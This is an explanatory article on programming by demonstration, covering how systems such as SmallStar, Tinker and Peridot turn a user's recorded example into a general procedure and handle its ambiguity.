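# Programming by demonstration and how systems decide what a user's example was meant to show

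## Why one demonstration fits many procedures

Programming by demonstration is a way of making computer programs without writing code. A user performs a task on real files, drawings or text while software records it. From this recording, called the demonstration, the software builds a procedure that can run on other material. The intended users know their work well, but most cannot program. David Canfield Smith created the first such system, Pygmalion, in 1975, according to Maulsby and Turransky in *A Programming by Demonstration Chronology*. AI agents that learn an office task from a screen recording are recent descendants. They face the same problem that occupied the early designers, which is that a recording contains what the user did but almost nothing about why.

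### Macro recorders

The macro recorder is the simplest relative of these systems. As Cypher (1993) describes in *The Practical Use of Macro Recording*, the user switches the recorder on, types, picks menu commands and clicks on things, and can then replay the whole sequence with a single command.

Literal replay can fail when the screen or the data changes. Cypher's introduction to *Watch What I Do*, a 1993 collection of much of the field's early work, describes a user who backs up a document called "May Advertisement" by dragging its icon. The recorder stores this as a drag from screen position (161, 90) to position (209, 201). After the windows and icons have moved, the replay instead drags a document called "Phone Numbers" into the "Price List" folder. Spreadsheet macros can fail less noticeably. A macro that copies cells A1 through A15, which hold this month's sales by employee, misses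 the last row once a sixteenth person joins the department.

Macros work much better in the text editor Emacs. Myers, in *Demonstrational Interfaces*, attributes this to what gets recorded. Emacs records its own editing commands. A Macintosh recorder such as Apple's MacroMaker sat outside the applications and received only raw mouse and keyboard events, so it might record a button press at (23, 456) but not the icon underneath. It also helps that most text-editing commands work relative to the cursor, so the user can apply an Emacs macro to new text by moving the cursor there.

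Recording objects instead of coordinates lets a program find an icon that has moved, but the program can still act on the wrong object. Halbert's doctoral thesis, *Programming by Example* (1984), describes how the first version of SmallStar stored each step as an operation on one particular icon, regardless of its position. Suppose a user copied a document named Clone, then edited and printed the copy, intending those steps to apply to "the copy just made". On the next run, the program made a new copy but edited and printed the old one from the demonstration, because that was the object in the recording.

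### What a recording leaves out

Halbert calls a phrase like "the copy just made" a data description, meaning a rule for finding the right object in a new situation instead of reusing the particular object the user touched. In a conventional program, the programmer writes out how to search for the object, but a user giving a demonstration searches by eye and then clicks, and the system records only the click.

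Halbert lists the possible reasons for picking an object. It may be a constant, the same on every run. It may be the result of an earlier step, such as the copy made by Clone. It may be a stand-in for something the user will supply next time. Or the user may have chosen it for some property, in which case the recording doesn't show which property mattered.

Halbert's book chapter *SmallStar* gives an example with three files: A.BAS, LETTER.TXT and A1.BAS. A person working at a command line deletes the BASIC programs by typing "delete \*.BAS", so the command contains the rule. A person with a mouse selects A.BAS and A1.BAS and deletes them, which fits the pattern "\*.BAS" but also "A\*.BAS" and "A\*.\*". These patterns give different results in a folder that holds B.BAS and AGENDA.TXT, where "\*.BAS" deletes B.BAS, "A\*.\*" deletes AGENDA.TXT, and "A\*.BAS" deletes nothing.

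The recording also lacks the program's loops, branches and arguments (the objects that change from one run to the next). A user who transfers one address card from an old address book to a new one may want to transfer every card, which requires set iteration, a loop that repeats the same steps for every object in a collection. The user may instead want to transfer only the cards whose state is "CA" or "California". Cypher, Kosbie and Maulsby, in *Characterizing PBD Systems*, distinguish set iteration from loops that run on a counter and loops that run until some condition holds. A recording of a single pass could be the start of any of these.

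Branches are even harder to infer because one demonstration follows only one path. The recording lacks the steps for the other case. It also lacks the test for choosing between the paths, since the user made that decision silently.

### The width of a pillar

In an example from Cypher and colleagues, a user of a drawing program is building an arch inside a square 120 pixels on a side. The first pillar is 40 pixels wide and 120 high. The user then draws the final pillar to the right of it, also 40 by 120, and the system has to work out why that pillar is 40 pixels wide.

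The pillar in the demonstration is 40 pixels wide, and that width fits at least six readings, where a reading is a general procedure that agrees with everything seen in the demonstration. The width could always be 40 pixels. It could be a third of the pillar's own height, a third of the enclosing square's width, the same as the first pillar's width, or a third of the first pillar's height. It could also be the width of whatever the user created in the command before last. Nothing in the drawing rules out any of these readings.

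The procedures give different results on a new drawing, such as one where the square is 240 pixels wide, the first pillar is 50 by 210, and the final pillar is 180 high.

| Reading of the final pillar's width | In the demonstration | In the new drawing |
|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 40 | 40 |
| A third of its own height | 120 ÷ 3 = 40 | 180 ÷ 3 = 60 |
| A third of the enclosing square's width | 120 ÷ 3 = 40 | 240 ÷ 3 = 80 |
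| The first pillar's width | 40 | 50 |
| A third of the first pillar's height | 120 ÷ 3 = 40 | 210 ÷ 3 = 70 |

(The reading about the command before last has no fixed answer here. It depends on the order in which the user draws things.)

At most one of these is the procedure the user intended. Inspecting the original arch more closely can't identify it, so the system needs information from outside the example.

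Extra examples help only when they differ in the respects that matter. If the user draws the second arch by hand and makes its final pillar 60 pixels wide, that rules out every reading in the table except "a third of its own height". But if the user instead repeats the first arch at double size, with a 240-pixel square and two pillars of 80 by 240, that rules out only "40 pixels", because the other four readings all give 80. Halbert makes the same complaint about the files, noting that a user who deletes A.BAS in one demonstration and A1.BAS in another has still not specified which pattern was meant. A user who has one procedure in mind has no particular reason to think about the alternatives, and so may not choose examples that rule them out.

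A designer can instead build in a preference. Cypher and colleagues sketch rules for the arch. Some generate candidates by looking for relations between parts of one object and between the same parts of different objects. Others rank the candidates, placing the ratios 1/1, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/3 above other ratios, and relations within an object above relations between objects. The rule about ratios takes priority over the rule about relations. Together, the rules produce "a third of its height".

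That result is fragile. Each of the proportional readings involves a ratio of 1/1 or 1/3, so the rule about ratios cannot separate them, and the choice depends on the weaker rule about staying within one object. If the designer had ranked 1/1 above 1/3, the rule about ratios would have selected the first pillar's width, and the pillar in the new drawing would be 50 pixels wide instead of 60. A person drawing an arch quite possibly cares more that the two pillars match than that each keeps its own proportions, in which case the rules as sketched pick the wrong reading.

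In machine learning, whatever does this selecting is called bias. Maulsby and Turransky credit Tom Mitchell with introducing the idea in 1980, as something a learning system needs in order to generalize at all. In their glossary for the field, Myers, Smith and colleagues explain why a neutral policy, such as always taking the most specific generalization or always taking the most general, does not work. The most specific generalization is just the list of examples already seen, so it covers nothing new, while the most general covers everything the user has not expressly ruled out.

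Bias can also come from the vocabulary a system uses to describe demonstrations, rather than from how it ranks possible readings. If a drawing system records which shapes touch but ignores their sizes, "40 pixels" can't be one of its readings. This makes choosing a reading easier, but it also prevents the system from learning procedures that depend on size.

Good preferences usually rest on domain knowledge, meaning what designers tell a system in advance about an application or an activity. Cypher and colleagues note that the Predictive Calculator, an early program that predicted a user's next keystroke from past sequences, had almost none, so it would learn meaningless strings such as "1 1 + + 1 1 + +". Kay, however, argued in the *Foreword* to *Watch What I Do* that people's intents vary so widely that a system can recognize only the simplest ones unless its designers severely restrict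 the context.

### Felicity conditions

The demonstration so far has been a good one, but real ones often are not. Ordinary conversation relies on tacit conventions, and *Human Procedural Skill Acquisition* extends this idea to teaching. Teaching a procedure is also communication, so it has its own conventions, which a student relies on without noticing. These conventions are called felicity conditions, a notion that Maulsby and Turransky trace to Kurt VanLehn in 1983. Cypher and colleagues apply four of them to software.

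A user should demonstrate every step of a procedure, even steps the example doesn't need. Someone might want a command that makes text bold and italic, but demonstrate it on a phrase that is already bold. The user chooses Make Italic and stops, since the phrase now looks right. The system records only that command, so running the procedure on plain text makes the text italic but not bold.

This failure is worse than the one in the pillar example, where the intended procedure was among the possible readings and the system could have found it by asking the user or using a better rule. Here, a system that takes the recorded commands literally will not consider a procedure containing Make Bold, because the user never chose that command. A system that looked only at the finished text would detect bold italic type, but it could not tell whether the user wanted the text to be bold or it just happened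 to be bold already.

Users should also demonstrate a procedure consistently, but they vary the order of steps when it doesn't matter to them and use different commands on different days to get the same result. Software that compares recordings step by step treats these variations as different procedures.

Most systems of the period also required the user to demonstrate the task without mistakes. Cypher and colleagues mention several remedies, including an undo command, software that detects a mistake and its correction and removes both, and letting the user edit errors out of the recording afterwards. Some learning algorithms tolerate noisy data, but they generally need many demonstrations, which defeats the purpose for a user who wants to do the task only once.

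The last condition is that the demonstration includes no extraneous activity. A user may select two or three things before settling on the right one. The extra selections aren't exactly mistakes, and it is hard for software to distinguish them from selections that matter.

### Who chooses the reading

Designers disagree about whether the system or the user should choose among the possible interpretations of a demonstration. Some systems, such as Peridot, Metamouse and Eager, infer a single interpretation and then show it to the user in some form. Others, such as Tinker and SmallStar, have the user specify every generalization.

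Myers distinguishes systems that infer from those that do not by whether they can propose a wrong action when the user has made no mistake. Bugs aside, only a system that infers can do this. It therefore has to show users its inferences, which can be intrusive, and let users undo them. A user who misses a wrong inference is left with a faulty procedure.

Ben Shneiderman coined the term "direct manipulation" for interfaces where people point at and drag things. At a conference panel in 1991, he argued that complex inferences leave users with less control and predictability. Myers answers that applications have become too complicated for any user to give a complete specification, so systems must do some guessing, and that proper feedback can deal with the loss of control.

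SmallStar is the simplest working example of the other approach. Halbert built it between 1980 and 1984 as a simulation of the Xerox Star, an office computer with icons, folders and a mouse. Halbert decided against inference because a system "cannot read the user's mind". The user presses Start Recording, does the task and presses Stop Recording. A transcript then appears in near-English, with small pictures for the documents and folders.

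Each document or folder in the transcript is a data description. SmallStar supplies a default description during recording, which for icons is always the name, regardless of the example. If the user drags a document called Treaty from a folder called Negotiations to the desktop, SmallStar records a program that looks for a document named Treaty inside a folder named Negotiations and moves it to the desktop.

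Perhaps the user meant the first document in the folder, whatever its name. In that case the user selects Treaty in the transcript and opens its description sheet, which offers four choices:

- NAME finds a document by its exact name or by a pattern such as "Chapter\*".
- POSITION takes the first or the last document in the folder.
- PROMPT has the program stop and ask for a document when it runs, which makes the document an argument.
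- ANY accepts every document in the folder.

Switching from NAME to POSITION and setting the position to FIRST gives the program the user wanted. ANY is for set iteration. The user marks the steps to repeat, chooses Repeat from a menu, and drops the "any document" description into a blank in the new loop. The program then empties the whole folder.

The user also adds branches after recording the demonstration. In Halbert's example, items on a mailing form go fourth class unless they weigh less than a pound. The user records the change from "Fourth" to "First" as if it always applied, then puts that step inside an "if" that tests the Weight field.

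In a harder case from the thesis, a customer orders five handsaws without knowing the part number, so the user records a program that copies the number from the handsaw row of a parts table into the order blank. By default, SmallStar describes that row by its position, row 2, so an order for any other part would get the handsaw's number. To fix this, the user opens the row's description sheet, switches it from row position to contents of fields, and puts a description of the order blank's Name field where the word "handsaw" would otherwise go. The program then finds the row that matches whatever the customer ordered.

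The repair works, but the user has to notice that it is needed. By Myers's test, SmallStar is a system that does not infer, but only because leaving a wrong default in place counts as the user's mistake.

The system does make one assumption automatically. If the user touches the same object twice, both steps share a single description, so correcting it for one step corrects it for the other. Halbert found that this assumption was rarely wrong. His thesis gives the exception of a user who wants to print two documents on two different printers, but sends both to the same one during the demonstration because the other is out of order that day. The user can split the shared description in two with a separate command.

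Halbert at first had users choose descriptions of objects while recording. Users, including Halbert, kept forgetting to do this, and prompting them at every object would have interrupted the task they were demonstrating. Correcting the transcript afterwards proved easier.

Five Xerox employees, including a secretary, a technical writer and a product planner, each tried the system for one to two hours. They had no trouble with the idea of a data description. Some stumbled over set iteration, which Halbert blamed on the word "any" (one of them would have preferred "every" or "all"). All five said they would use the feature if the real Star had it. Halbert took notes but ran no controlled comparison. All five had also done at least a little programming or begun a course in it, so the trials provide very little evidence about people who have never programmed, the group Halbert most wanted to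 reach.

The method limited users to the choices on the description sheet. One participant wanted a program that would pick the two newest documents in a folder, but the sheet had no such choice. Halbert considered letting users add their own descriptions. Someone would then have to program the search behind each new one, often in a conventional programming language, and Halbert had built SmallStar so that users wouldn't have to use such a language.

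## Tinker, which has the user say what matters

Tinker's users describe an object with any valid Lisp expression instead of a description sheet. Henry Lieberman built the system at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1979, and *A Session with TINKER* (Lieberman and Hewitt, 1980) gave an early demonstration of it. Tinker's users know they are writing a program. They pick sample data and work through the procedure on it one step at a time, seeing each result immediately, while Tinker writes the general version as ordinary Lisp code.

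In the *Tinker* chapter of *Watch What I Do*, Lieberman traces the idea to children learning Logo, a language that Seymour Papert's group at MIT developed for teaching. Logo has a "turtle", a cursor that draws as it moves. A child who typed "Forward 100" and "Right 120" three times got a triangle. To turn this into a reusable procedure, the child had to retype the commands inside a definition. This time the turtle didn't move, so some children thought the computer was broken.

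Around 1971 a teacher, Cynthia Solomon, got round this with a program called Instant Turtle. It recorded the commands a child typed, and its Teach command turned them into a procedure. But these procedures could not take arguments, choose between alternatives or call one another. Lieberman wanted the same immediate feedback in a language without those limits.

### Why Tinker does not guess

Tinker does no inferencing and asks the user to resolve any ambiguity, according to the summary sheet at the end of Lieberman's chapter. Surveys still often group it with systems that guess what the user meant. Aoki (1999), in *A Survey of Demonstrational User Interfaces*, describes it alongside Peridot and Eager and chooses not to separate systems that infer from systems that don't. Myers (1986), in *What are Visual Programming, Programming by Example, and Program Visualization?*, lists it under "Programming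 by Example", a label that covered both kinds, but Myers's chart puts a star beside every system that infers, and Tinker has no star.

This was a deliberate choice. Other researchers at the time were trying to infer whole programs from pairs of inputs and outputs. Lieberman (1982) objects in *Seeing What Your Programs Are Doing* that any example can be generalized in potentially infinite ways, and that any rule for choosing among them tends to work only in a narrow domain.

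A small function from Halbert's thesis shows what Tinker does instead. Suppose the list (1 2 3) should give 2. From the input and output alone, the rule might be to take the second item, take the middle item, or subtract one from the length of the list. For (5 6 7 8 9), those rules give 6, 7 and 4.

In Tinker, the user has to show how to get the answer. The user applies "cdr", a Lisp function that drops the first item of a list, and gets (2 3). The user then applies "car", which returns the first item, and gets 2. Tinker records both steps, so the new function always returns the second item.

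Tinker does make one small choice for the user by filling in a function's argument when only one object on the screen could plausibly supply it.

### Stacking two blocks

A recording of the steps does not specify which objects they should apply to next time. Lieberman's main example of how Tinker deals with this is a program that stacks toy blocks.

Lisp puts a function's name first, followed by its arguments, all inside parentheses. So (Move-Block Block-A Block-B) puts Block-A on top of Block-B. Move-Block already exists, but it can't deal with a block that has another block on top of it. The user wants a new function, Stack, that clears away any obstacles first.

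The user begins with an easy case in which nothing is on top of either block. They type (Stack Block-A Block-B), as if Stack already existed, and mark this as a new example. The user also names the two arguments, so that Block-A becomes an example of a "From" block and Block-B an example of a "To" block.

Both blocks now appear in an object list, which Lieberman calls the Snapshot Window. Each line shows a result, meaning the actual value in this example, and the code that produced it. For Block-A, the result is the block itself and the code is From.

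Next, the user types "Move-Block" and selects the two lines as its arguments. Block-A moves onto Block-B on the screen. Tinker carries out the step using the lines' results but records their code, so the program contains (Move-Block From To) rather than (Move-Block Block-A Block-B). The program will now stack any two blocks that have nothing on them.

The code in each line is a data description. SmallStar's users correct such descriptions after recording, but Cypher and colleagues point out that Tinker's users can see the description while selecting the object.

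### A block in the way

In the second example, the user wants to put Block-X on Block-Y, but Block-Z is on Block-X. The user types (Stack Block-X Block-Y) and marks it as another new example.

The user could finish quickly by moving Block-Z to the table and then moving Block-X onto Block-Y. The result would look right on the screen, but the program would refer to Block-Z specifically, so it would still try to move Block-Z if a different block were in the way on the next run.

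What matters about Block-Z is that it is on top of the block the user wants to move, and the user has to say so. Lieberman's blocks come with a function called Above, which returns whatever block is on top of a given block. The user types "Above" and selects the line for Block-X, and a third line appears in the list:

| Result in this example | Code that produced it |
|---|---|
| Block-X | From |
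| Block-Y | To |
| Block-Z | (Above From) |

If the user selects Block-Z from this line, the program will look for whatever is on top of the From block each time it runs.

Given suitable drawing functions, the same method would settle how to compute the pillar's width in the arch example. A user who wanted matching pillars would look up the first pillar's width, get 40, and select that line. Someone who wanted a pillar a third as wide as it is high would divide 120 by 3 and select that line. Both lines would show 40, but their code would be different.

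### Which example is most similar?

Moving Block-Z to the table is also a stacking job, and on another run the block in the way might have a block on top of it too. So the user calls Stack again, this time on (Above From) and the table. This makes Stack recursive, meaning that it calls itself.

At this point, however, Stack has two definitions. One is the finished definition from the first example, and the other is the one that the user is still demonstrating. Tinker has no rule yet for choosing between them, so it asks the user which example (Stack Block-Z The-Table) is most similar to, and offers two answers:

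- (Stack Block-A Block-B)
- (Stack Block-X Block-Y)

The user picks the first, because Block-Z has nothing on it. Tinker runs the simple definition, and Block-Z moves to the table. The user then moves Block-X onto Block-Y, which completes the second example.

The answer affects only what Tinker runs during the demonstration. The program contains a call to Stack, so on later runs the complete procedure deals with the obstacle and anything on top of it.

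Users can also start with the complicated case and supply the simple one when the demonstration reaches it.

### Asking for a test

Tinker now has two examples of Stack with different steps, and the program needs a way to choose between them. In Pygmalion, the user had to foresee a branch like this and insert it during the demonstration. Tinker detects the difference and asks the user for a test that separates the two cases. Lieberman compares this to a bright student who raises a hand to ask how the teacher decided which method to use.

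Tinker displays the two examples together, each in its own window, and evaluates the user's test in both as the user builds it. The test must be true in one window and false in the other. Here the user applies the function Cleartop?, which checks that a block has nothing on it, to the From block. This is true for Block-A and false for Block-X, so Tinker accepts the test. Applying Cleartop? to the To block would not work, because Block-B and Block-Y are both clear, so the test would be true in both windows.

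Written out in Lisp, the finished procedure is roughly this:

```
(defun Stack (From To)
  (if (Cleartop? From)
      (Move-Block From To)
      (progn
        (Stack (Above From) The-Table)
        (Move-Block From To))))
```

If the From block is clear, the program moves it onto the To block. If not, the program first stacks whatever is above the From block on the table, and then makes the move. ("Progn" just runs several steps in order.)

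The program can handle a tower of three blocks, even though the user never demonstrated one. Suppose Block-Q is on Block-R, Block-P is on Block-Q, and the user wants Block-R on Block-S. Block-R isn't clear, so the program calls Stack on Block-Q. Block-Q isn't clear either, so the program calls Stack on Block-P, which goes to the table. Block-Q then moves to the table, and Block-R moves onto Block-S.

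Lieberman then adds a third example, with an obstacle on the To block. After that, the program can handle obstacles on both blocks at once. For this to work, the user presumably has to end the third demonstration by calling Stack again, because a direct call to Move-Block would leave the From block unchecked. Tinker leaves choices like this to the user.

### What the test does not guarantee

A second program, from Lieberman's 1982 memo, shows Tinker generalizing too far and the user correcting it. The program performs alpha-beta search, which lets chess programs avoid examining every possible move.

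Lieberman's first tree represents a game in which you choose the left or right side, and your opponent then chooses one of the two numbers on that side. You want the highest number and your opponent wants the lowest. The left side has 4 and 3, and the right side has 1 and 2. The left side is worth 3 to you, because your opponent will choose the 3. The search can stop as soon as it finds the 1 on the right, because the right side can't be worth more than 1.

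The user demonstrates this, and Tinker produces a program that skips the last number in every tree. That is wrong for the next tree, which has 4 and 3 on the left and 7 and 6 on the right. The right side is worth 6, but the program would answer 3.

So the user demonstrates the second tree as a new example, this time looking at the last number. When Tinker prompts for a test, the user correctly supplies whether the value of the left side is greater than the first number on the right. This is true in the first tree, where 3 is greater than 1, and false in the second, where 3 is less than 7.

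But Tinker would also have accepted a wrong test, such as whether the first number on the right is less than 5, because that is true for 1 and false for 7. For a tree with 4 and 3 on the left and 4 and 10 on the right, the correct answer is 4. The program would skip the 10 and return 3, because the first number on the right is less than 5.

Two examples are consistent with many possible tests for choosing between branches, just as one drawing of an arch is consistent with many rules for the width of a pillar. Lieberman's chapter argues that building branches from examples leaves no untested code in the finished program. Each branch has run on at least one example, but that doesn't show that the program will choose the right branch on new data.

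### What users need to know

Tinker's great advantage is its range. Lieberman says it can produce any procedure that Lisp can express, including those with branches and recursion. It also follows what the user specifies, with no hidden bias toward one reading of the example. If the user selects Block-Z as (Above From), the program contains exactly that description.

In return, the user has to do most of the generalizing. In the block example, the user must realize that Block-Z matters because of where it is, know that Above can express this, and use it before moving the block. If there were no such function, the user would have to write one. A user who forgets to use Above will get a program that works in the demonstration and fails later. Tinker displays the code, so the mistake is visible, but only to someone who can read the code and thinks to check it.

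These demands make it hard to say who Tinker was for. Lieberman's 1981 note *Tinker* presents it as a tool for AI programmers, whose problems are often too complex to specify fully before they start writing code. The later chapter presents it as a system for beginners. Halbert thought users should already know how to program in Lisp, though they need not be very experienced. *Sketch-n-Sketch* (2019), a paper on a programming tool for drawings, likewise notes that Tinker's users work with symbols close to the underlying Lisp.

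A beginner might still benefit from seeing each result. Lieberman compares ordinary programming to blindfold chess. A written list of moves contains as much information as a chessboard, but few people can play from the list, because they have to keep the position in their heads. Tinker shows the result of each step, so a user can catch a mistake before building on it.

Halbert reports that Lieberman found this especially effective for programs that draw, where mistakes show up on the screen at once. One of Lieberman's examples was a game of Pong. Lieberman's *Constructing Graphical User Interfaces By Example* (1982) makes a similar case for previewing a program's graphics while writing it.

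All of this evidence comes from demonstrations by Tinker's own designer. There appears to be no published test of Tinker with other users, not even a small trial like SmallStar's. Lieberman ends the chapter by arguing that Tinker "should be" a superior way to learn programming, because examples are so important in teaching. In support, he cites a child who could not reliably add numbers on paper but could add up the value of coins when buying something. That is some reason to think that people learn well from concrete cases, but a Tinker user is in the teacher's position and has to choose the examples and name the features that matter. Lieberman's accounts of Tinker include no data on whether beginners can do that.

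## Peridot, which guesses from ordered rules and asks for confirmation

A Tinker user has to work out which relations matter and express each one in Lisp. Peridot looks for likely relations itself by checking what the user has drawn against a list of rules. It asks in English about each one it finds and writes the code if the user answers yes.

Brad Myers completed Peridot in 1987 as part of his doctorate at the University of Toronto. It lets designers of graphical interfaces, including those who can't program, draw a menu, scroll bar or other small part of an interface and show how it should respond to the mouse. Peridot then produces Lisp code that an application can call. Myers and Buxton, in *Creating highly-interactive and graphical user interfaces by demonstration*, explain that these parts took a long time to program and that most design tools of the day couldn't create them. With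 the earlier tool Menulay, for example, a designer could arrange buttons and text, but a programmer had to write the parts that moved.

### Drawing with example data

A drawing of a menu has to contain particular words, so the designer starts by typing in example data, such as a list of labels. The data is made up of parameters, which stay the same while the interface is on the screen, and "active values", which change as someone uses it. In a menu, the labels are a parameter and the currently selected label is an active value.

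Peridot generalizes the drawing by adding constraints, which are relations that the software maintains. If a constraint makes a menu's border fit around its labels, the border grows when an application supplies longer labels. Earlier drawing systems such as Thinglab and Juno also had constraints, but users had to specify them. Myers argues in *Peridot* that this made those systems difficult to use.

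Peridot infers constraints from the picture, not from a trace of the designer's actions. If a designer draws a rectangle in the wrong place, drags it somewhere else and then resizes it, Peridot uses only the result, although it may ask a question after each edit. Unnecessary actions therefore cause much less trouble than they do in a macro recorder.

### Fifty rules about pictures

Peridot has about 60 rules, 50 of them for graphical constraints. Each of the 50 has a test, a constraint, and a message for asking the designer whether to add it. The tests allow some tolerance, so the designer can draw quickly and roughly.

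Whenever the designer draws or edits an object, Peridot tries the rules in a fixed order until a test passes, and then displays that rule's message. The designer has three possible answers:

- "Yes" adds the constraint, and Peridot immediately redraws the objects to fit it exactly.
- "No" makes Peridot go on to the other rules.
- "Almost" keeps the relation but lets the designer change a number in it, such as the distance between two objects.

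The order of Peridot's rules depends partly on the types of the objects. For instance, a string of text is more likely than a rectangle to belong at the top center of another rectangle. The order also depends on how common each relation seemed to be and how specific each rule is. Peridot first checks the rules that determine both an object's size and its position.

To see why specificity matters, suppose the designer draws a 40-pixel white square in the middle of a 60-pixel black square. One rule would keep an even 10-pixel border around the white square, and another would only center it. If the black square grows to 100 pixels, the first rule makes the white square 80 pixels wide, while the second leaves it at 40.

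Both relations are true of the drawing. If Peridot asked about centering first, the designer might well say yes, but that would leave the white square's size undecided. Asking about the even border first can settle both its position and its size with one answer.

Peridot can also combine rules that each determine only some of an object's properties. For example, the black bar that highlights a menu item gets its left edge and width from a rectangle, and its top edge and height from the item's text.

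Given the arch from the first section, Peridot would presumably ask whether the final pillar should be the same size as the first, at a fixed distance from it. That relation determines everything about the pillar and is common in interfaces. Menu designers don't usually need a relation like "a third of its own height", so it would come late in the order or not appear at all.

### One row of a property sheet

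Myers's main example is a property sheet, a panel that lists options with a box beside each one. The designer names the new procedure PropSheet and gives it a parameter called Items. The example value for Items is a list of text styles, starting with Bold. The designer then draws the first row:

1. The designer draws a gray rectangle, which will be the shadow of a button.
2. The designer draws a black rectangle for the button's background. Peridot asks whether it should be the same size as the gray one, offset by 9 pixels. The designer types "y", and Peridot corrects the black rectangle's size.
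3. The designer draws a white rectangle inside the black one, and Peridot infers that it should have an even border.
4. The designer selects Bold from the example list and adds it to the drawing. Peridot infers that the text should be centered vertically to the right of the white rectangle.

The code for the text refers to the first element of Items, so another application can supply a different word. The designer specified this reference by choosing the word from the list, much as a Tinker user chooses the line that contains the right code. Peridot only has to infer where to put the text.

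### From two rows to the whole list

The designer now copies the whole row to a new position and changes the copied text to the second element of Items. Using the first two elements of a list triggers another rule, and Peridot asks whether to display the rest of the list in the same way. When the designer agrees, the remaining rows appear.

Peridot infers this set iteration from two examples. It always proposes displaying the whole list because interfaces so commonly do this, even though the two rows would also fit a panel meant to have only two options.

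Peridot still has to determine which objects to repeat, so it counts the objects the designer created between the two pieces of text. Here there are three rectangles, so each row consists of three rectangles and a piece of text.

It then compares each object in the first row with its partner in the second. Properties that are the same in both rows are treated as constants, and properties that differ become variables. Suppose the white boxes have these measurements, in pixels from the top left of the window:

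| Property | First row | Second row | Inferred third row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left edge of the box | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Top edge of the box | 100 | 140 | 180 |
| Width of the box | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Text | First element of Items | Second element | Third element |

Two rows aren't enough to prove that the spacing is constant. The gap might start at 40 pixels and then widen, but Peridot considers only simple differences. If it can't calculate how an object should change, it tells the designer. Myers notes that other systems had trouble distinguishing variables from constants, and attributes Peridot's success to its limited domain, where objects usually change in simple ways.

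The constraints need generalizing too. In the drawing, the word Bold is centered beside one particular box, but the third label has to be centered beside the third box. The finished program therefore generates a name for each object as it runs and builds the constraints from those names.

The loop rule does use one part of the designer's actions, the order of drawing. The designer must draw the objects in the same order in both rows, with nothing else in between, and the text must come last in each row. Otherwise the count is wrong. If the text came before the white rectangle, Peridot would still propose a loop, but it would ask the designer to select the objects that belong in it. The Copy command preserves the order automatically, and Myers reports that users didn't notice the restrictions on drawing the rows together and putting the text last.

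### Showing what the mouse should do

To finish the property sheet, the designer places a check mark in one of the boxes, then has to show that clicking a box selects it. The designer is already using the real mouse to give commands, so Peridot provides a picture of a mouse. The designer puts its nose on the check mark, with the middle button down, and gives the MOUSEDependent command.

Peridot uses the constraints already in the drawing to guess what behavior the designer wants. The check mark is centered inside an object that belongs to a loop, so Peridot guesses that the check mark should pick out items from the loop. If an object were constrained to move inside another object, Peridot would guess a scroll bar. If neither applies, it guesses that the object should blink on and off or move freely.

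Peridot's guess also depends on the example data. The active value for the selected options is a list containing Italic and Underline, so Peridot assumes that people can select several options at once. If the designer had supplied a single item instead of a list, Peridot would have assumed that people could select only one.

Finally, the designer has to say whether a click should toggle an option, set it or clear it. Specifying an interaction takes about eight questions, each with a one-letter answer. Peridot uses some of them to confirm its guesses and others to get information that the demonstration doesn't contain.

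Designers can also give negative examples. In a menu that grays out unavailable items, the designer can demonstrate that the highlight should not appear over those items.

### How well it worked

For graphical constraints, Peridot's first guess was right about 80% of the time, and it almost always found the right rule within three guesses. Myers added 16 of the 50 graphical rules because of user testing. Most of these came from the first users, and the later users needed no new rules. This is some evidence that a fairly short list of rules can cover the relations people want in ordinary menus and buttons.

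Ten people tried the system for about two hours each. Five were experienced programmers, and the other five had used a mouse but could not program. After about an hour and a half of guided instruction, they could create a menu of their own design without help. This is better evidence about non-programmers than SmallStar's trials, but it shows only that they could make a menu. The chapter does not report whether their menus also worked with other lists of labels.

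Myers also asked six expert programmers to create a particular menu with whatever hardware and software they preferred. Some wrote it from scratch and others modified existing code. They took between 50 and 500 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 minutes in Peridot.

The slowest time in Peridot was less than a third of the fastest programmer's. But the Peridot times don't include learning the system. Someone who first needed an hour and a half of instruction would have taken longer than the fastest programmer to make one menu, and would have saved time only by making more. Myers calls both tests informal, and the second used only one menu, of a kind Peridot was designed to produce.

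### Answering yes without checking

Myers describes three protections against wrong guesses. Peridot asks before it applies a rule, the designer can see the result immediately, and the designer can undo it. All three depend on the designer recognizing a mistake.

In practice, people tended to answer yes to every question because they assumed the computer knew what it was doing. If the first guess is right 80% of the time, a drawing that needs ten constraints will have two wrong first guesses on average. A designer who accepts every guess will build them into the program.

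The designer sees the result immediately but may still miss a wrong constraint. Peridot proposes a constraint only if the drawing already roughly fits it, so applying a wrong one may barely change the picture. In the example of the two squares, an even border and a centered square look identical until the black square changes size. To find the mistake, the designer has to resize that square or try the interface with other data.

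A wrong answer can also affect later guesses, since Peridot uses the existing constraints to decide how the mouse should work.

Unlike SmallStar, Peridot also gives the designer no readable program to check afterwards. It can display its Lisp code, but that window is mainly for debugging Peridot itself and isn't part of the normal layout. Myers thought that a programming language would be too hard for non-programmers to learn. To change a loop, the designer instead selects any object in it, and Peridot returns to the original two rows for editing. This avoids awkward questions, such as what it would mean to change only the fourth row, but the designer must already know that something is wrong.

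Myers writes in a later survey that Peridot's users did not seem to mind its occasional wrong guesses. That is less reassuring if many of them accepted guesses without checking. The 80% figure may be too high for the same reason if Myers counted a guess as right whenever the designer accepted it.

### Outside the narrow domain

A fixed order of rules works in Peridot because people who draw menus want similar things. Myers contrasts Peridot with PED, an earlier program that tidied drawings by inferring relations between their parts. Systems like PED were unpopular because they often guessed wrong, and users found it hard to see what had changed and correct the mistakes. Peridot could ignore most of the relations possible in a general drawing.

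Peridot also could not handle keyboard input, displays of trees and graphs, or objects that people create while using an application. A designer could draw a palette of circuit parts, for example, but could not define how the parts would behave once someone had placed them in a circuit. To make a submenu appear after a menu choice, the designer had to write Lisp by hand.

Most of what Peridot could build is now routine. *ReDemon UI* (2025), a paper on creating web interfaces by demonstration, calls Peridot the closest earlier system but describes the low-level work Peridot handled as largely obsolete.

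Myers's next design tool, Lapidary, removed most of Peridot's restrictions but also stopped inferring graphical constraints. Lapidary was part of Garnet, a larger set of interface tools that Myers wanted people to use in practice. Myers explains in *Garnet* that inferring constraints seemed "too risky for the first version". Designers instead chose constraints from menus and dialog boxes, with Lisp available for unusual cases.

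Lapidary's menus worked because Peridot had shown that a few simple constraints cover the vast majority of cases. But this weakens the argument for guessing, since a system that recognizes only a short list of relations could show the designer the list instead of guessing. Guessing still means the designer doesn't have to know when a relation is needed or how to specify it. It also tidies rough drawings. Peridot's users thought this was worth the time they spent answering questions and correcting mistakes.

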